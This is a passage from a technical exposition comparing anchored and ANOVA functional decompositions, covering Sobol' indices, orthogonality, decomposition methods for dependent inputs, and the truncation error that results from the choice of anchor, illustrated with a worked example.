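Multiplying out the first product gives an alternating sum again. Where the anchored formula has the output at a hybrid point, this one has an expected output with the inputs in $v$ held at their values in $x$:

$$f_u(x)=\sum_{v\subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|v|}\,E[f(X)\mid X_v=x_v].$$

The recursion changes in the same way. The constant is the mean of $f$, and each further term is what the smaller ones leave over:

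$$f_\varnothing=E[f(X)],\qquad f_u(x)=E[f(X)\mid X_u=x_u]-\sum_{v\subsetneq u}f_v(x).$$

An ANOVA term averages to zero over any one of its inputs, whatever values the others take, because $A_j(I-A_j)=0$. An anchored term is instead zero when any one of its inputs equals its anchor value. The zero-average condition determines the ANOVA terms uniquely. The proof is the same induction as before, with averages over the inputs outside $u$ replacing evaluations at $x_u{:}c_{-u}$.

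The averages exist only if $f$ has a finite mean, and the results on variance below also need a finite mean square. But the ANOVA terms don't depend heavily on any single output, whereas an error in the output at the anchor affects every anchored term. With continuous inputs, an error at one point doesn't change the ANOVA terms.

### The running example under uniform inputs

Take $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+4x_1x_2$ again, with both inputs uniform on $[0,1]$. The mean is $0.5+1+1=2.5$. Averaging over $x_2$ leaves $3x_1+1$, and averaging over $x_1$ leaves $4x_2+0.5$. Subtracting the mean from each gives the main effects, and whatever remains of $f$ is the interaction:

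$$f(x)=2.5+3\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+4\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)+4\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

At the corner $(1,1)$, where $f=7$, the four terms are 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 1. With the anchor at $(0,0)$ they are 0, 1, 2 and 4. The interaction shrinks from 4 to 1 because most of $4x_1x_2$ is predictable from one input at a time:

$$4x_1x_2=1+2\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+2\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)+4\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

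When $x_2$ has its average value of one half, $4x_1x_2$ has slope 2 in $x_1$. The ANOVA decomposition adds this slope to the main effect of $x_1$, which is why that effect has slope 3. The decomposition anchored at $(0,0)$ computes its $x_1$ term only from values on the line $x_2=0$, where $4x_1x_2$ is zero.

We can't solve these integrals analytically for a black box, but we can estimate them by sampling. For example, we can estimate the expected output at $x_1=1$, which is 4, by averaging the outputs for 1,000 random values of $x_2$. These outputs have a standard deviation of about 1.73, so the estimate has a standard error of about 0.055. The ANOVA main effect also requires the overall mean, 2.5, which needs a separate sample. The anchored main effect at the same point takes two evaluations and has no sampling error.

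### Orthogonality and the variance decomposition

The extra computation buys a property that the anchored terms lack. Any two different ANOVA terms are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero:

$$E[f_u(X)f_v(X)]=0\qquad\text{for } u\neq v.$$

To prove this, we choose an input $j$ that belongs to only one of the two sets, say $u$, and average the product over $X_j$ first. Since $f_v$ doesn't depend on $x_j$, it factors out of the average, leaving $A_jf_u$, which is zero. The proof needs independence only for this averaging step, where $X_j$ must have the same distribution whatever values the other inputs take.

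Every term except the constant has mean zero, so the variance of $f$ is the average of $\bigl(\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}f_u\bigr)^2$. Expanding the square produces the squares of the terms and their cross products, and the cross products average to zero. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}f(X)=\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\sigma_u^2,\qquad \sigma_u^2=E[f_u(X)^2].$$

In the running example, the ANOVA terms have variances of $9/12=0.75$ for $x_1$, $16/12\approx1.333$ for $x_2$ and $16/144\approx0.111$ for the interaction. These add up to the variance of $f$, about 2.194.

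Anchored terms have variances too, but these don't add up to the variance of $f$, because the terms are correlated:

| Variance of | ANOVA | Anchor $(0,0)$ | Anchor $(1,1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect of $x_1$ | 0.750 | 0.083 | 2.083 |
| Main effect of $x_2$ | 1.333 | 0.333 | 3.000 |
| Interaction | 0.111 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Sum of the three | 2.194 | 1.194 | 5.861 |
| Contribution of covariances | 0 | 1.000 | −3.667 |
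| Variance of $f$ | 2.194 | 2.194 | 2.194 |

With the anchor at $(0,0)$, the term variances sum to 1.194, which is 1.0 less than the variance of the function. The difference comes from covariances, because $x_1$ and $4x_1x_2$ tend to be large together, as do $2x_2$ and $4x_1x_2$. With the anchor at $(1,1)$, the main effects are negatively correlated with the interaction, so the term variances sum to 5.861, more than the variance of the function.

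The interaction accounts for 5% of the variance of $f$ under ANOVA. The interaction anchored at $(0,0)$ has a variance equal to 35% of the same total, but this isn't a share of the total, because the variances of the three anchored terms add up to only 54% of it. Reading the 35% as a share would suggest that $f$ is far from additive on the unit square, although a sum of two one-input functions accounts for 95% of its variance.

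### Sobol' indices

Dividing by the total variance turns the variances into shares. The Sobol' index of a set $u$ is

$$S_u=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\operatorname{Var}f(X)},$$

and the indices of all nonempty sets add up to 1. In the example they are 0.342 for $x_1$, 0.608 for $x_2$ and 0.051 for the pair.

With many inputs there are too many sets to list, so analysts usually report sums. The total index of input $j$ is the sum of $S_u over every set $u$ that contains $j$. It is 0.392 for $x_1$ and 0.658 for $x_2$, which add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. If an input's total index is zero, $f$ doesn't depend on that input, except on a set of probability zero, so one can fix the input without loss. An input whose main-effect index is zero may still affect $f$ through interactions. For a group of inputs, the superset importance is the sum of $\sigma_u^2$ over every set $u$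 that contains the whole group. If it is zero, $f$ has no interaction that involves all the inputs in the group.

One can estimate these sums without computing a single term, by using hybrid points whose two parts are both random. Draw $X$ and $Z$ independently from the input distribution and compare $f(X)$ with $f(X_u{:}Z_{-u})$. The two points share the inputs in $u$, so any term on a subset of $u$ has the same value at both. Every other term has at least one redrawn input, over which it averages to zero. The covariance of the two outputs is therefore

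$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(X),\,f(X_u{:}Z_{-u})\bigr)=\sum_{\varnothing\neq v\subseteq u}\sigma_v^2.$$

For the total index of input $j$, redraw only that input. Terms that don't involve $j$ cancel in the difference of the two outputs. Each of the others contributes twice its variance to the mean square, so

$$\tfrac12E\bigl[(f(X)-f(X_{-j}{:}Z_j))^2\bigr]=\sum_{u\ni j}\sigma_u^2.$$

In the running example, redrawing $x_1$ changes the output by $(1+4X_2)(X_1-Z_1)$. Half the mean square of that change is 0.861, which equals $0.75+0.111$. A standard sampling scheme requires $N(d+2)$ evaluations to estimate the main-effect and total indices of all $d$ inputs, where $N$ is the sample size. With 20 inputs and $N=1{,}000$, that is 22,000 evaluations. The resulting 40 indices describe $f$ as a whole and don't explain any particular output.

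The variances also measure how many inputs act together. The mean dimension is the average order of the terms, weighted by their variances, and it equals the sum of the total indices. In the example it is 1.05. A stricter measure, the effective dimension in the superposition sense, is the smallest order $s$ such that the terms up to order $s$ account for at least 99% of the variance. Here it is 2, because the main effects account for only 95%. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* justifies the 99% threshold by its use in numerical integration. A method that integrates those terms almost exactly, and does no better than random sampling on the rest, can cut the error variance by a factor of a hundred. The paper also cites a model of mortgage payments in which Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen inferred that main effects made up about 99.96%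 of the variance.

### When the two decompositions coincide

The ANOVA decomposition is the same as the anchored decomposition at $c$ exactly when every ANOVA term is zero wherever one of its inputs $x_i$ equals $c_i$, because only the anchored decomposition has terms with this property. In the running example, every ANOVA term has this property at $c=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the two decompositions are the same for that anchor.

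The same holds for every multilinear function, meaning one that is linear in each input when the others stay fixed. Averaging a linear function of $x_j$ gives the same result as evaluating it at the mean of $X_j$, so $A_j$ and $P_j$ have the same effect on a multilinear function when $c_j=E[X_j]$. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two decompositions agree for multilinear functions when the inputs are independent and the anchor is at the mean.

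A square is enough to break the agreement. Let $g(x)=x_1x_2+x_1^2x_3$, with three independent uniform inputs. The ANOVA interactions are

$$g_{12}=\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right),\qquad g_{13}=\left(x_1^2-\tfrac13\right)\left(x_3-\tfrac12\right).$$

The term $g_{12}$ vanishes at $x_1=c_1$ only if $c_1=\tfrac12$, and $g_{13}$ only if $c_1=1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$. No anchor satisfies both conditions, because the mean of $x_1^2$ is larger than the square of the mean of $x_1$. With $c_1=\tfrac12$, the anchored main effect of $x_2$ has the same slope as in ANOVA, $1/2$, but that of $x_3$ has slope $1/4$ instead of $1/3$.

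Step functions can fail for a simpler reason. Consider again the function that is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above one half, and 0 otherwise. With uniform inputs its mean is $1/4$, and each ANOVA main effect is $+1/4$ above the step and $-1/4$ below it. These main effects are never zero, so they can't be anchored main effects, which are zero at the anchor. The two decompositions also differ more here than in the running example. Each of the three ANOVA terms has a third of the variance, but with the anchor at $(0,0)$, both anchored main effects are zero everywhere and the interaction is the whole function. Both decompositions are correct, because changing either input alone from the anchor can't raise the output, but knowing that $x_1$ is above one half doubles the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5.

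Any function whose inputs take only the values 0 and 1 equals some multilinear function on those inputs, so its anchored terms match its ANOVA terms when the anchor is the mean of the inputs. But a black box that accepts only zeros and ones can't be evaluated at a mean such as $(0.5,\dots,0.5)$, so this match is of little practical use for such functions. For other functions, averaging the anchored terms over randomly drawn anchors recovers the ANOVA terms.

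### Anchored terms are orthogonal in another sense

Orthogonality depends on the inner product, the rule that assigns a number to each pair of functions. The proof above uses $E[f(X)g(X)]$. Anchored terms are orthogonal under an inner product that uses derivatives along the lines, planes and higher-dimensional slices through the anchor:

$$\langle f,g\rangle_c=\sum_{u\subseteq1:d}\int_{[0,1]^{|u|}}\partial^uf(x_u{:}c_{-u})\;\partial^ug(x_u{:}c_{-u})\,dx_u.$$

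The functions on the unit cube for which this makes sense and is finite form an anchored Sobolev space of smoothness one. "Smoothness one" means that the formula takes at most one derivative in each input. The corresponding squared norm, a measure of the size of $f$, is

$$\|f\|_c^2=\sum_{u\subseteq1:d}\int_{[0,1]^{|u|}}\bigl|\partial^uf(x_u{:}c_{-u})\bigr|^2dx_u.$$

The part for the empty set is $f(c)^2$.

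For the anchored term $f_u^c$ on $u$, only the part of the sum that belongs to the set $v=u$ can be nonzero. If $v$ contains an input outside $u$, the derivative with respect to that input is zero because $f_u^c$ doesn't depend on it. If $v$ is a proper subset of $u$, some input of $u$ is fixed at its anchor value. The term is zero on that whole slice, and so are its derivatives along the slice. Two terms on different sets therefore have inner product zero, and the squared norm of $f$ is the sum of the squared norms of its anchored terms.

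In the running example with the anchor at $(0,0)$, the constant, the two main effects and the interaction contribute 0, 1, 4 and 16, for a total of 21. These are squared slopes, so they describe how steeply $f$ changes rather than how much it varies over the inputs. With the anchor at $(1,1)$, the contributions are 49, 25, 36 and 16, for a total of 126. A sum that depends so strongly on the anchor is a poor measure of importance. Numerical analysts instead use the norm to bound the worst error that an integration or approximation method can make on any function of a given size.

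There is also an unanchored Sobolev norm, which averages each derivative over the inputs outside $u$ before squaring:

$$\|f\|^2=\sum_{u\subseteq1:d}\int_{[0,1]^{|u|}}\left(\int_{[0,1]^{d-|u|}}\partial^uf(x)\,dx_{-u}\right)^2dx_u.$$

The ANOVA terms for uniform inputs are orthogonal in the corresponding inner product as well. The running example gives $6.25+9+16+16=47.25$.

For a fixed number of inputs $d$, each norm is at most a constant times the other, but the constant can grow exponentially with $d$. Analysts limit this growth by dividing the part of the norm for each $u$ by a weight $\gamma_u$, so that a small weight increases that term's contribution. Griebel and Oswald (2016), in *Hilbert function space splittings on domains with infinitely many variables*, give a condition on the weights under which the anchored and ANOVA norms stay equivalent with infinitely many inputs. Under such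 a condition, an error bound in one norm carries over to the other with a constant that doesn't depend on $d$.

### What fails when inputs are dependent

The orthogonality proof averages over one input while the others stay fixed, and that step fails when the inputs are dependent. The definition of the terms also becomes ambiguous, because there are different ways to average. Suppose $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, where both inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. This function has no interaction in any ordinary sense.

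One option is to average conditionally on the remaining inputs. Given $x_1$, the expected value of $X_2$ is $0.5x_1$, so the main effects are $1.5x_1$ and $1.5x_2$. The recursion then adds an interaction of $-0.5(x_1+x_2)$ so that the terms sum to $f$. The variances of the main effects alone sum to 4.5, while the variance of $f$ is 3. Minimality also fails, because conditional averages are not commuting projections. For example, averaging out $x_2$ given $x_1$ turns the function $x_2$ into $0.5x_1$, and averaging out $x_1$ given $x_2$ then gives $0.25x_2$, which still depends on $x_2$ even though both inputs have been averaged out.

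The other option is to draw the removed inputs without regard to the ones that remain. This gives the main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no interaction, as one would hope. But the variances of these effects add up to 2 instead of 3, because the remaining 1 comes from their covariance. This option also relies on outputs at unrealistic hybrid points. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, warn that using such points can make the estimates inaccurate, especially for flexible models such as neural networks.

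When the inputs are dependent, no choice of terms restores all the properties that ANOVA terms have under independence. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) points out that mutual orthogonality follows from the independence of the inputs and cannot be imposed in general.

### Repairs for dependent inputs

The standard repair asks for less. In 2007 Giles Hooker proposed a generalized functional ANOVA that keeps orthogonality only between a term and the functions of fewer of its own inputs:

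$$E[f_u(X)\,g(X_v)]=0\qquad\text{for every } v\subsetneq u \text{ and every function } g \text{ with finite mean square.}$$

This condition is called hierarchical orthogonality. An interaction must be uncorrelated with any function of a proper subset of its inputs, but two main effects may be correlated. Hooker obtained all the terms together by solving a least-squares problem under these constraints. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the condition to Stone (1994) and Huang (1998).

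For $x_1+x_2$, the generalized terms are $x_1$ and $x_2$, with no interaction at any correlation below 1. The product $x_1x_2$ is more surprising. When the two normal inputs are independent it is a pure interaction. With correlation 0.5 it becomes

$$x_1x_2=0.5+0.4(x_1^2-1)+0.4(x_2^2-1)+\bigl(x_1x_2-0.4x_1^2-0.4x_2^2+0.3\bigr),$$

where the last bracket is the interaction and averages to zero given either input. Main effects appear because a large positive or negative $x_1$ now tends to come with an $x_2$ of the same sign, so $x_1$ alone helps to predict the product. The terms therefore describe $f$ and the input distribution jointly. The decomposition anchored at $(0,0)$ has the single term $x_1x_2$ whatever the correlation.

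When the inputs are dependent, the variance is no longer the sum of the terms' variances. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) defines an index for each set as the variance of its term plus the term's covariances with the other terms, divided by the total variance. The indices add up to 1 and reduce to Sobol' indices when the inputs are independent, but they can be negative. For $f(x)=x_1-0.2x_2$ with correlation 0.5, the index of $x_1$ is about 1.07 and that of $x_2$ is about $-0.07$. An input with a negative index offsets variation that comes from the inputs it is correlated with, so its index is hard to interpret as a share of the variance. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) reports the two parts separately, as a structural contribution (the variance)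 and a correlative contribution (the covariances).

The terms are unique only if the dependence between inputs is limited. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, for example, $f=x_1$ could be a main effect of either input. Chastaing and colleagues require the joint density to be at least a fixed fraction of the product of the densities of any two complementary groups of inputs. Correlated normal inputs violate this, because a large positive $x_1$ with a large negative $x_2$ is far rarer than it would be under independence. Il Idrissi and colleagues require only that no group of inputs determines another, and that a matrix built from the strongest possible correlations between functions of different groups is positive definite. Two normal inputs meet these weaker conditions at any correlation strictly between $-1$ and $1$. Il Idrissi and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, the alternating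 sum of conditional expectations gives the generalized terms only if the inputs are independent, so dependent inputs require a different method of computing them.

Such a method was hard to find for years. A 2020 algorithm by Lengerich and colleagues handles tree ensembles, models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, but it requires the input distribution. The algorithm in Bénard (2025), *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, uses a data sample instead. Because each tree is constant on rectangular cells, the algorithm requires the terms to be constant on cells too and imposes the orthogonality conditions cell by cell. The result is a least-squares problem, and the time needed to solve it grows in proportion to the sample size. The terms are exactly hierarchically orthogonal for a single tree but only approximately so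 for the whole ensemble, because different trees have different cells. The approximation is good when the input density varies little within a cell.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) is one of two papers from 2026 that give explicit building blocks for the terms. For categorical inputs, it builds each term from simple functions divided by the probability of the category combination. It finds their coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. Solving exactly for all interactions is practical up to about 10,000 possible combinations of categories, and the solution is unique only if every combination has positive probability. With more inputs, the method can compute the constant and the main effects and put everything else into one residual term.

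*Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends the idea to continuous inputs on $[-1,1]^d$ with a density bounded above and away from zero. For a pair of inputs, the building blocks are

$$\frac{\phi_m(x_1)\,\phi_n(x_2)}{p_{12}(x_1,x_2)},$$

up to a constant factor, where $\phi_m$ and $\phi_n$ are Legendre polynomials of degree at least one and $p_{12}$ is the joint density of the pair. Multiplying by any function of $x_1$ and taking the expectation brings in the density once more, so it cancels. The remaining integral over $x_2$ is zero because these polynomials integrate to zero. This proves hierarchical orthogonality in two lines, and Ferrere and colleagues show that the blocks for all sets of inputs together represent every function with finite mean square in exactly one stable way.

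Computing the decomposition then reduces to estimating coefficients from data. The paper's estimator is a proof of concept, with no theory of how fast its error shrinks. It also depends on estimated densities, which are hard to get for large groups of inputs. In the paper's experiments, terms of order one and two captured most of the variance of the model output, so the densities of single inputs and pairs may often be enough.

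Unlike the anchored decomposition, the generalized ANOVA decomposition can work with only the model's outputs at observed inputs, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves on input combinations that never occur.

| | Anchored | ANOVA, independent inputs | Generalized ANOVA, dependent inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | An anchor and an output at every hybrid point | A distribution for each input and a finite mean; a finite mean square for variances | A joint distribution or a data sample, a finite mean square and limits on the dependence |
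| Condition on a term | Zero when any of its inputs equals its anchor value | Zero average over any one of its inputs | Uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its inputs |
| Uniqueness | Unique for each anchor | Unique for each set of input distributions | Unique if no group of inputs determines another and the dependence is not too strong |
| Orthogonality | In the anchored Sobolev inner product, for smooth functions | Between all terms, in mean square | Only between a term and terms on subsets of its inputs |
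| Variance of $f$ | Term variances plus covariances | Sum of the term variances | Term variances plus covariances |
| Cost | $2^k$ evaluations for an order-$k$ term at one point | Averages over up to $d$ inputs for each term; $N(d+2)$ evaluations for all main-effect and total indices | A joint fit of many terms, often with estimated densities |
| Question | How does the output change when these inputs move from the anchor to $x$? | How do these inputs shift the expected output, and how much variance do they account for? | Which part of the output requires these inputs together, given how inputs occur in the data? |

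## Random anchors, truncation error and the choice of anchor

An anchored term depends on the anchor. If the anchor's coordinates are drawn independently from the distributions of the inputs, the term's average over anchors is the ANOVA term for the same set of inputs. We can use this to calculate how much less accurate an anchored approximation is, on average, than an ANOVA approximation of the same order.

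### Averaging the terms over anchors

Write $f_u^c$ for the anchored term with anchor $c$, and $f_u$ for the ANOVA term. For a random anchor $C$, the term $f_u^C(x)$ is the usual alternating sum of the outputs $f(x_v{:}C_{-v})$ over the subsets $v$ of $u$. Now average over $C$ with $x$ fixed. Since the inputs are independent, the average of $f(x_v{:}C_{-v})$ is $E[f(X)\mid X_v=x_v]$. Putting this into the sum gives the formula for the ANOVA term, so

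$$E\bigl[f_u^C(x)\bigr]=f_u(x).$$

In the running example, $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+4x_1x_2$ with uniform inputs, the anchored main effect of $x_1$ is $(1+4c_2)(x_1-c_1)$. Over random anchors, the two factors are independent with means $3$ and $x_1-\tfrac12$, so their product averages to the ANOVA main effect $3(x_1-\tfrac12)$. A single anchor can give a value far from this average. At $x_1=1$, where the ANOVA main effect is 1.5, the anchored value ranges from 0 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1.09. Averaging over 100 random anchors reduces the standard error to about 0.11.

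In practice the anchors are often rows of a data set, and the values within a row are usually dependent. The averaged terms still add up to $f$, because the anchored terms add up to $f$ for every anchor. The decomposition also remains minimal, because a term that is zero for every anchor has an average of zero. So if $f$ has no interactions above order two, averaging introduces none. But the averaged terms are no longer ANOVA terms and are no longer orthogonal.

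For example, let $f(x)=x_1x_2$, where both inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Averaging the anchored terms over rows from this distribution gives

$$x_1x_2=0.5-0.5-0.5+(x_1x_2+0.5).$$

The second and third numbers are the main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is $-0.5$ for every value of its input, so neither averages to zero, and their product averages to 0.25.

Many explanation methods remove inputs by replacing them with values drawn from the data without regard to the inputs they keep. Gevaert and Saeys list KernelSHAP among these methods, along with permutation feature importance, which shuffles one input's values and records how much the model's error grows. A user who wants proper ANOVA terms could shuffle every column of the data separately before drawing anchors, which makes the coordinates independent. The terms are then orthogonal under the shuffled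 distribution but not under the real one, and the anchors may be unrealistic.

### Squaring before averaging

Averaging an anchored term and then taking its mean square gives the ANOVA variance $\sigma_u^2$. Taking the mean square first gives something larger. Draw $X$ and $C$ independently from the input distribution, so that the inputs outside $u$ are random too. For every nonempty $u$,

$$E\bigl[f_u^C(X)^2\bigr]=2^{|u|}\sum_{v\supseteq u}\sigma_v^2.$$

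The sum on the right is the superset importance of $u$. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* credits this identity to a 2006 paper by Liu and Owen and calls $f_u^C(X)$ an interaction contrast.

To prove it, we write $f$ as the sum of its ANOVA terms $f_v$ and take the contrast of each. If $v$ lacks some input of $u$, the contrast of $f_v$ is zero, because $f_v$ doesn't depend on that input. If $v$ contains all of $u$, the contrast adds and subtracts $2^{|u|}$ values of $f_v$, each with mean square $\sigma_v^2$. Any two of these values differ in some input $j$ of $u$, where one has $X_j$ and the other has $C_j$. Their product averages to zero over $X_j$ alone, since an ANOVA term averages to zero over any one of its inputs. The mean square of the contrast is therefore $2^{|u|}\sigma_v^2$. The contrasts of two different ANOVA terms are uncorrelated because one term depends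 on an input that the other lacks.

The interaction in the running example is $4(X_1-C_1)(X_2-C_2)$. The differences $X_1-C_1$ and $X_2-C_2$ each have mean square $1/6$, so the mean square of the interaction is $16/36\approx0.444$, or $4\times0.111$, in agreement with the formula. For a single input, the identity is again the formula for the total index.

The identity gives a way to estimate superset importance by sampling. Draw many pairs $X$ and $C$, compute the contrast for each, average the squares and divide by $2^{|u|}$. There is also a less costly formula. For two sets $u$ and $w$ with no input in common,

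$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f_u^C(X),f_w^C(X)\bigr)=(-1)^{|u|+|w|}\sum_{v\supseteq u\cup w}\sigma_v^2.$$

The importance of a pair is thus the covariance of two main effects with the same random anchor. Each draw takes three evaluations instead of four, because neither main effect needs the point with both inputs moved. In the running example the covariance is $(-\tfrac13)(-\tfrac13)=0.111$. A covariance estimated from a small sample can be negative, unlike an average of squares.

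### Inputs that cause one another

*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* uses these contrasts to define importance for dependent inputs whose causal order is known. The idea comes from twin studies. Suppose that genes $G$ and environment $E$ are independent and determine a trait $Y(G,E)$. Imagine a twin with the same environment and a fresh draw of genes $G'$. The share of variation that the genes explain is

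$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(Y(G,E)-Y(G',E)\bigr)}{2\operatorname{Var}Y(G,E)}.$$

This is the total index of $G$, so nothing is new as long as the inputs are independent.

When one input affects another, the method redraws each input's own source of variation instead of the input itself. A causal diagram shows which inputs directly affect which others. Each input is then a function of its direct causes and an independent noise variable. Substituting these functions into one another makes the output a function of the noise variables alone. Because the noise variables are independent, all the results for ANOVA terms and anchored contrasts apply to them. The outcome can also have its own noise variable, whose share measures the variation that the inputs don't explain.

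Take $f=x_1+x_2$ with the same correlated normal inputs as before, and suppose that $x_1$ causes $x_2$. Then $x_2=0.5x_1+e_2$, where $e_2$ has variance 0.75, and the output is $1.5x_1+e_2$. Its variance is 3, of which $x_1$ explains 2.25, or 75%, and $x_2$ explains the other 25%. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the shares are reversed. The data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which input causes the other.

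The causal order can matter even when the inputs are statistically independent. In the paper's example, $Y=W_1W_2$, where each input is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If neither input affects the other, $Y$ is a pure interaction, and the total index of each input is 100%. If instead $W_2=W_1E_2$, where $E_2$ is an independent random sign, the two inputs are still statistically independent, but $Y=W_1^2E_2=E_2$. The share of $W_1$ is then zero, the share of $W_2$ is 100%, and there is no interaction.

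This approach needs assumptions that data can't fully test. The diagram has to be right, and the contrasts compare what would have happened to the same individual under different circumstances, which nobody can observe together. Data alone therefore usually give only a range for each share. The paper gets single values by assuming comonotonicity, which means roughly that an individual who would rank high under one set of circumstances would rank equally high under any other. Under this assumption, it analyses income inequality by sex, race and education, and finds that sex and education explain a substantial part of it, and that this part changes with age.

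### What truncation loses

Truncation keeps the terms up to some order $k$ and drops the rest. If the terms are ANOVA terms, the mean squared error is the variance of the dropped terms,

$$e_k=\sum_{|u|>k}\sigma_u^2,$$

and no other sum of functions of at most $k$ inputs has a smaller one. To see why, let $f_{\le k}$ be the truncated ANOVA sum and $g$ any competitor. The difference $f-f_{\le k}$ contains only terms with more than $k$ inputs. Such a term is orthogonal to every function of $k$ or fewer inputs, because it has an input that the function lacks and averages to zero over it. So

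$$E[(f-g)^2]=e_k+E[(f_{\le k}-g)^2]\ge e_k.$$

An anchored truncation is one of these alternatives, so when the terms are exact, its mean squared error can equal that of the ANOVA truncation but cannot be lower.

How much worse is it for a random anchor? For $k=0$ both truncations are constants. The ANOVA constant is the mean of $f$, with error $\operatorname{Var}f(X)$. The anchored constant is $f(C)$. Since $f(X)$ and $f(C)$ are independent and have the same mean and variance,

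$$E\bigl[(f(X)-f(C))^2\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}f(X)+\operatorname{Var}f(C)=2\operatorname{Var}f(X).$$

The expected error is exactly twice the ANOVA error.

For $k=1$, truncating the running example omits only the interaction. Its ANOVA variance is 0.111 and its mean square over random anchors is 0.444, so the ratio is 4. Rahman proves that, at every order $k$, the expected error of an anchored truncation is at least $2^{k+1}e_k$. Wang had already found the results for $k=0$ and $k=1$ with uniform inputs, and Rahman extended them to other distributions and higher orders.

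The general case follows from the argument for squared contrasts. Consider an ANOVA term of order $m>k$. The anchored truncation approximates it by a weighted sum of its values at hybrid points, with the binomial weights given earlier for truncated sums. These values are uncorrelated with one another and with the exact value, so the squared weights add up. The expected error is therefore

$$\sum_{m=k+1}^{d}\left[1+\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\binom{m-j-1}{k-j}^2\right]\sum_{|u|=m}\sigma_u^2.$$

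The bracket is the factor by which a random anchor multiplies the error from an omitted term of order $m$:

| Highest order kept | Omitted order 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 92 |
| 2 | | | 8 | 32 | 92 | 1,982 |
| 3 | | | | 16 | 112 | 17,222 |

The first number in each row is $2^{k+1}$. Since the factor never falls as $m$ grows, this proves the lower bound, and the factor for $m=d$ gives an upper bound. For $k=1$ the upper bound is $(d^2-d+2)e_1$, and for $k=2$ it is

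$$\tfrac14\bigl(d^4-2d^3-d^2+2d+8\bigr)e_2.$$

With 20 inputs these are $382e_1$ and $35{,}912e_2$. The second factor is one more than the noise factor of 35,911 found earlier for the same truncation, because a 20-input ANOVA term behaves like independent noise at the hybrid points. The expected error reaches the upper bound only when the omitted part of $f$ is a single interaction of all $d$ inputs. It stays near the lower bound if most of the omitted variance is in terms of order $k+1$.

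Adding another order of terms never increases the error of an ANOVA approximation, but it can increase the error of an anchored one. If all the variance of $f$ is in one interaction of ten inputs, the expected error of the anchored approximation is twice the variance when only the constant is kept, and 17,222 times the variance when the terms up to order three are kept. The extra terms only add error, because the best approximation of order three or less is a constant.

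Rahman concludes that anchored approximations should be used with caution. The results assume independent inputs, a finite variance, exact terms and an anchor drawn from the input distribution. They apply to the average over anchors, so they don't show how well a carefully chosen anchor can do.

### Choosing an anchor

The first-order truncation of the running example has error

$$16\left[\tfrac1{12}+\left(c_1-\tfrac12\right)^2\right]\left[\tfrac1{12}+\left(c_2-\tfrac12\right)^2\right].$$

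This is 0.111 at the centre, the same as for ANOVA, and 1.778 at each corner. About 63% of anchors have an error below the average of 0.444, because a minority of poor anchors near the corners raises the average. Choosing the anchor well can therefore reduce the error a lot, if one can do so without knowing $f$ in advance.

In 2003, Sobol' suggested evaluating $f$ at a moderate number of trial points, estimating its mean, and using the trial point whose output is closest to that mean as the anchor. This is the right choice for $k=0$, where the error is the variance plus $(f(c)-E[f(X)])^2$, but it doesn't guarantee a small error when higher-order terms are included. In the running example, $f$ equals its mean of 2.5 both at the centre and at $(1,0.25)$, but the first-order error at $(1,0.25)$ is 0.778, which is seven times the error at the centre and well above the average for a random anchor.

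Zhang, Choi and Karniadakis proposed a rule for choosing the anchor when $f$ is a product of one-input factors, $f(x)=\prod_j g_j(x_j)$, and no factor changes sign. The rule picks each $c_j$ so that $g_j(c_j)$ is halfway between the factor's largest and smallest values. This minimizes the factor's largest deviation from $g_j(c_j)$, relative to $g_j(c_j)$, and these relative deviations appear in a bound on the largest error over the domain. For mean squared error, each factor's average is a better target. If $g_j(c_j)=E[g_j(X_j)]$ for every $j$, fixing an input has the same effect on $f$ as averaging over it, so the anchored decomposition is the ANOVA decomposition. Such an anchor exists when the factors are continuous and each input ranges over an interval, but finding it requires knowing the factors, and a user of a black box usually doesn't know them.

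*On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point* recommends placing the anchor at the centre of a quadrature grid, a set of points for computing integrals. For uniform inputs this is the centre of the cube. For other distributions it is the single point of the simplest Gaussian quadrature rule, where each input equals its mean. Finding the centre takes no evaluations of $f$.

The paper compared this choice with a random anchor and with the two other rules on six functions of ten inputs. Five came from a standard collection for testing integration methods: a cosine wave, a product of peaks, a peak in one corner, a Gaussian bump, and a function with a kink along each axis. The sixth was a product of tenth roots. The test measured the relative error in the integral of the truncated sum, for uniform inputs. Most of these errors fell to about $10^{-6}$, but every anchor did worse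 on the function with kinks. The centre appeared to be best for all six functions. A second test, with beta-distributed inputs and fewer of the rules, led to the same overall conclusion.

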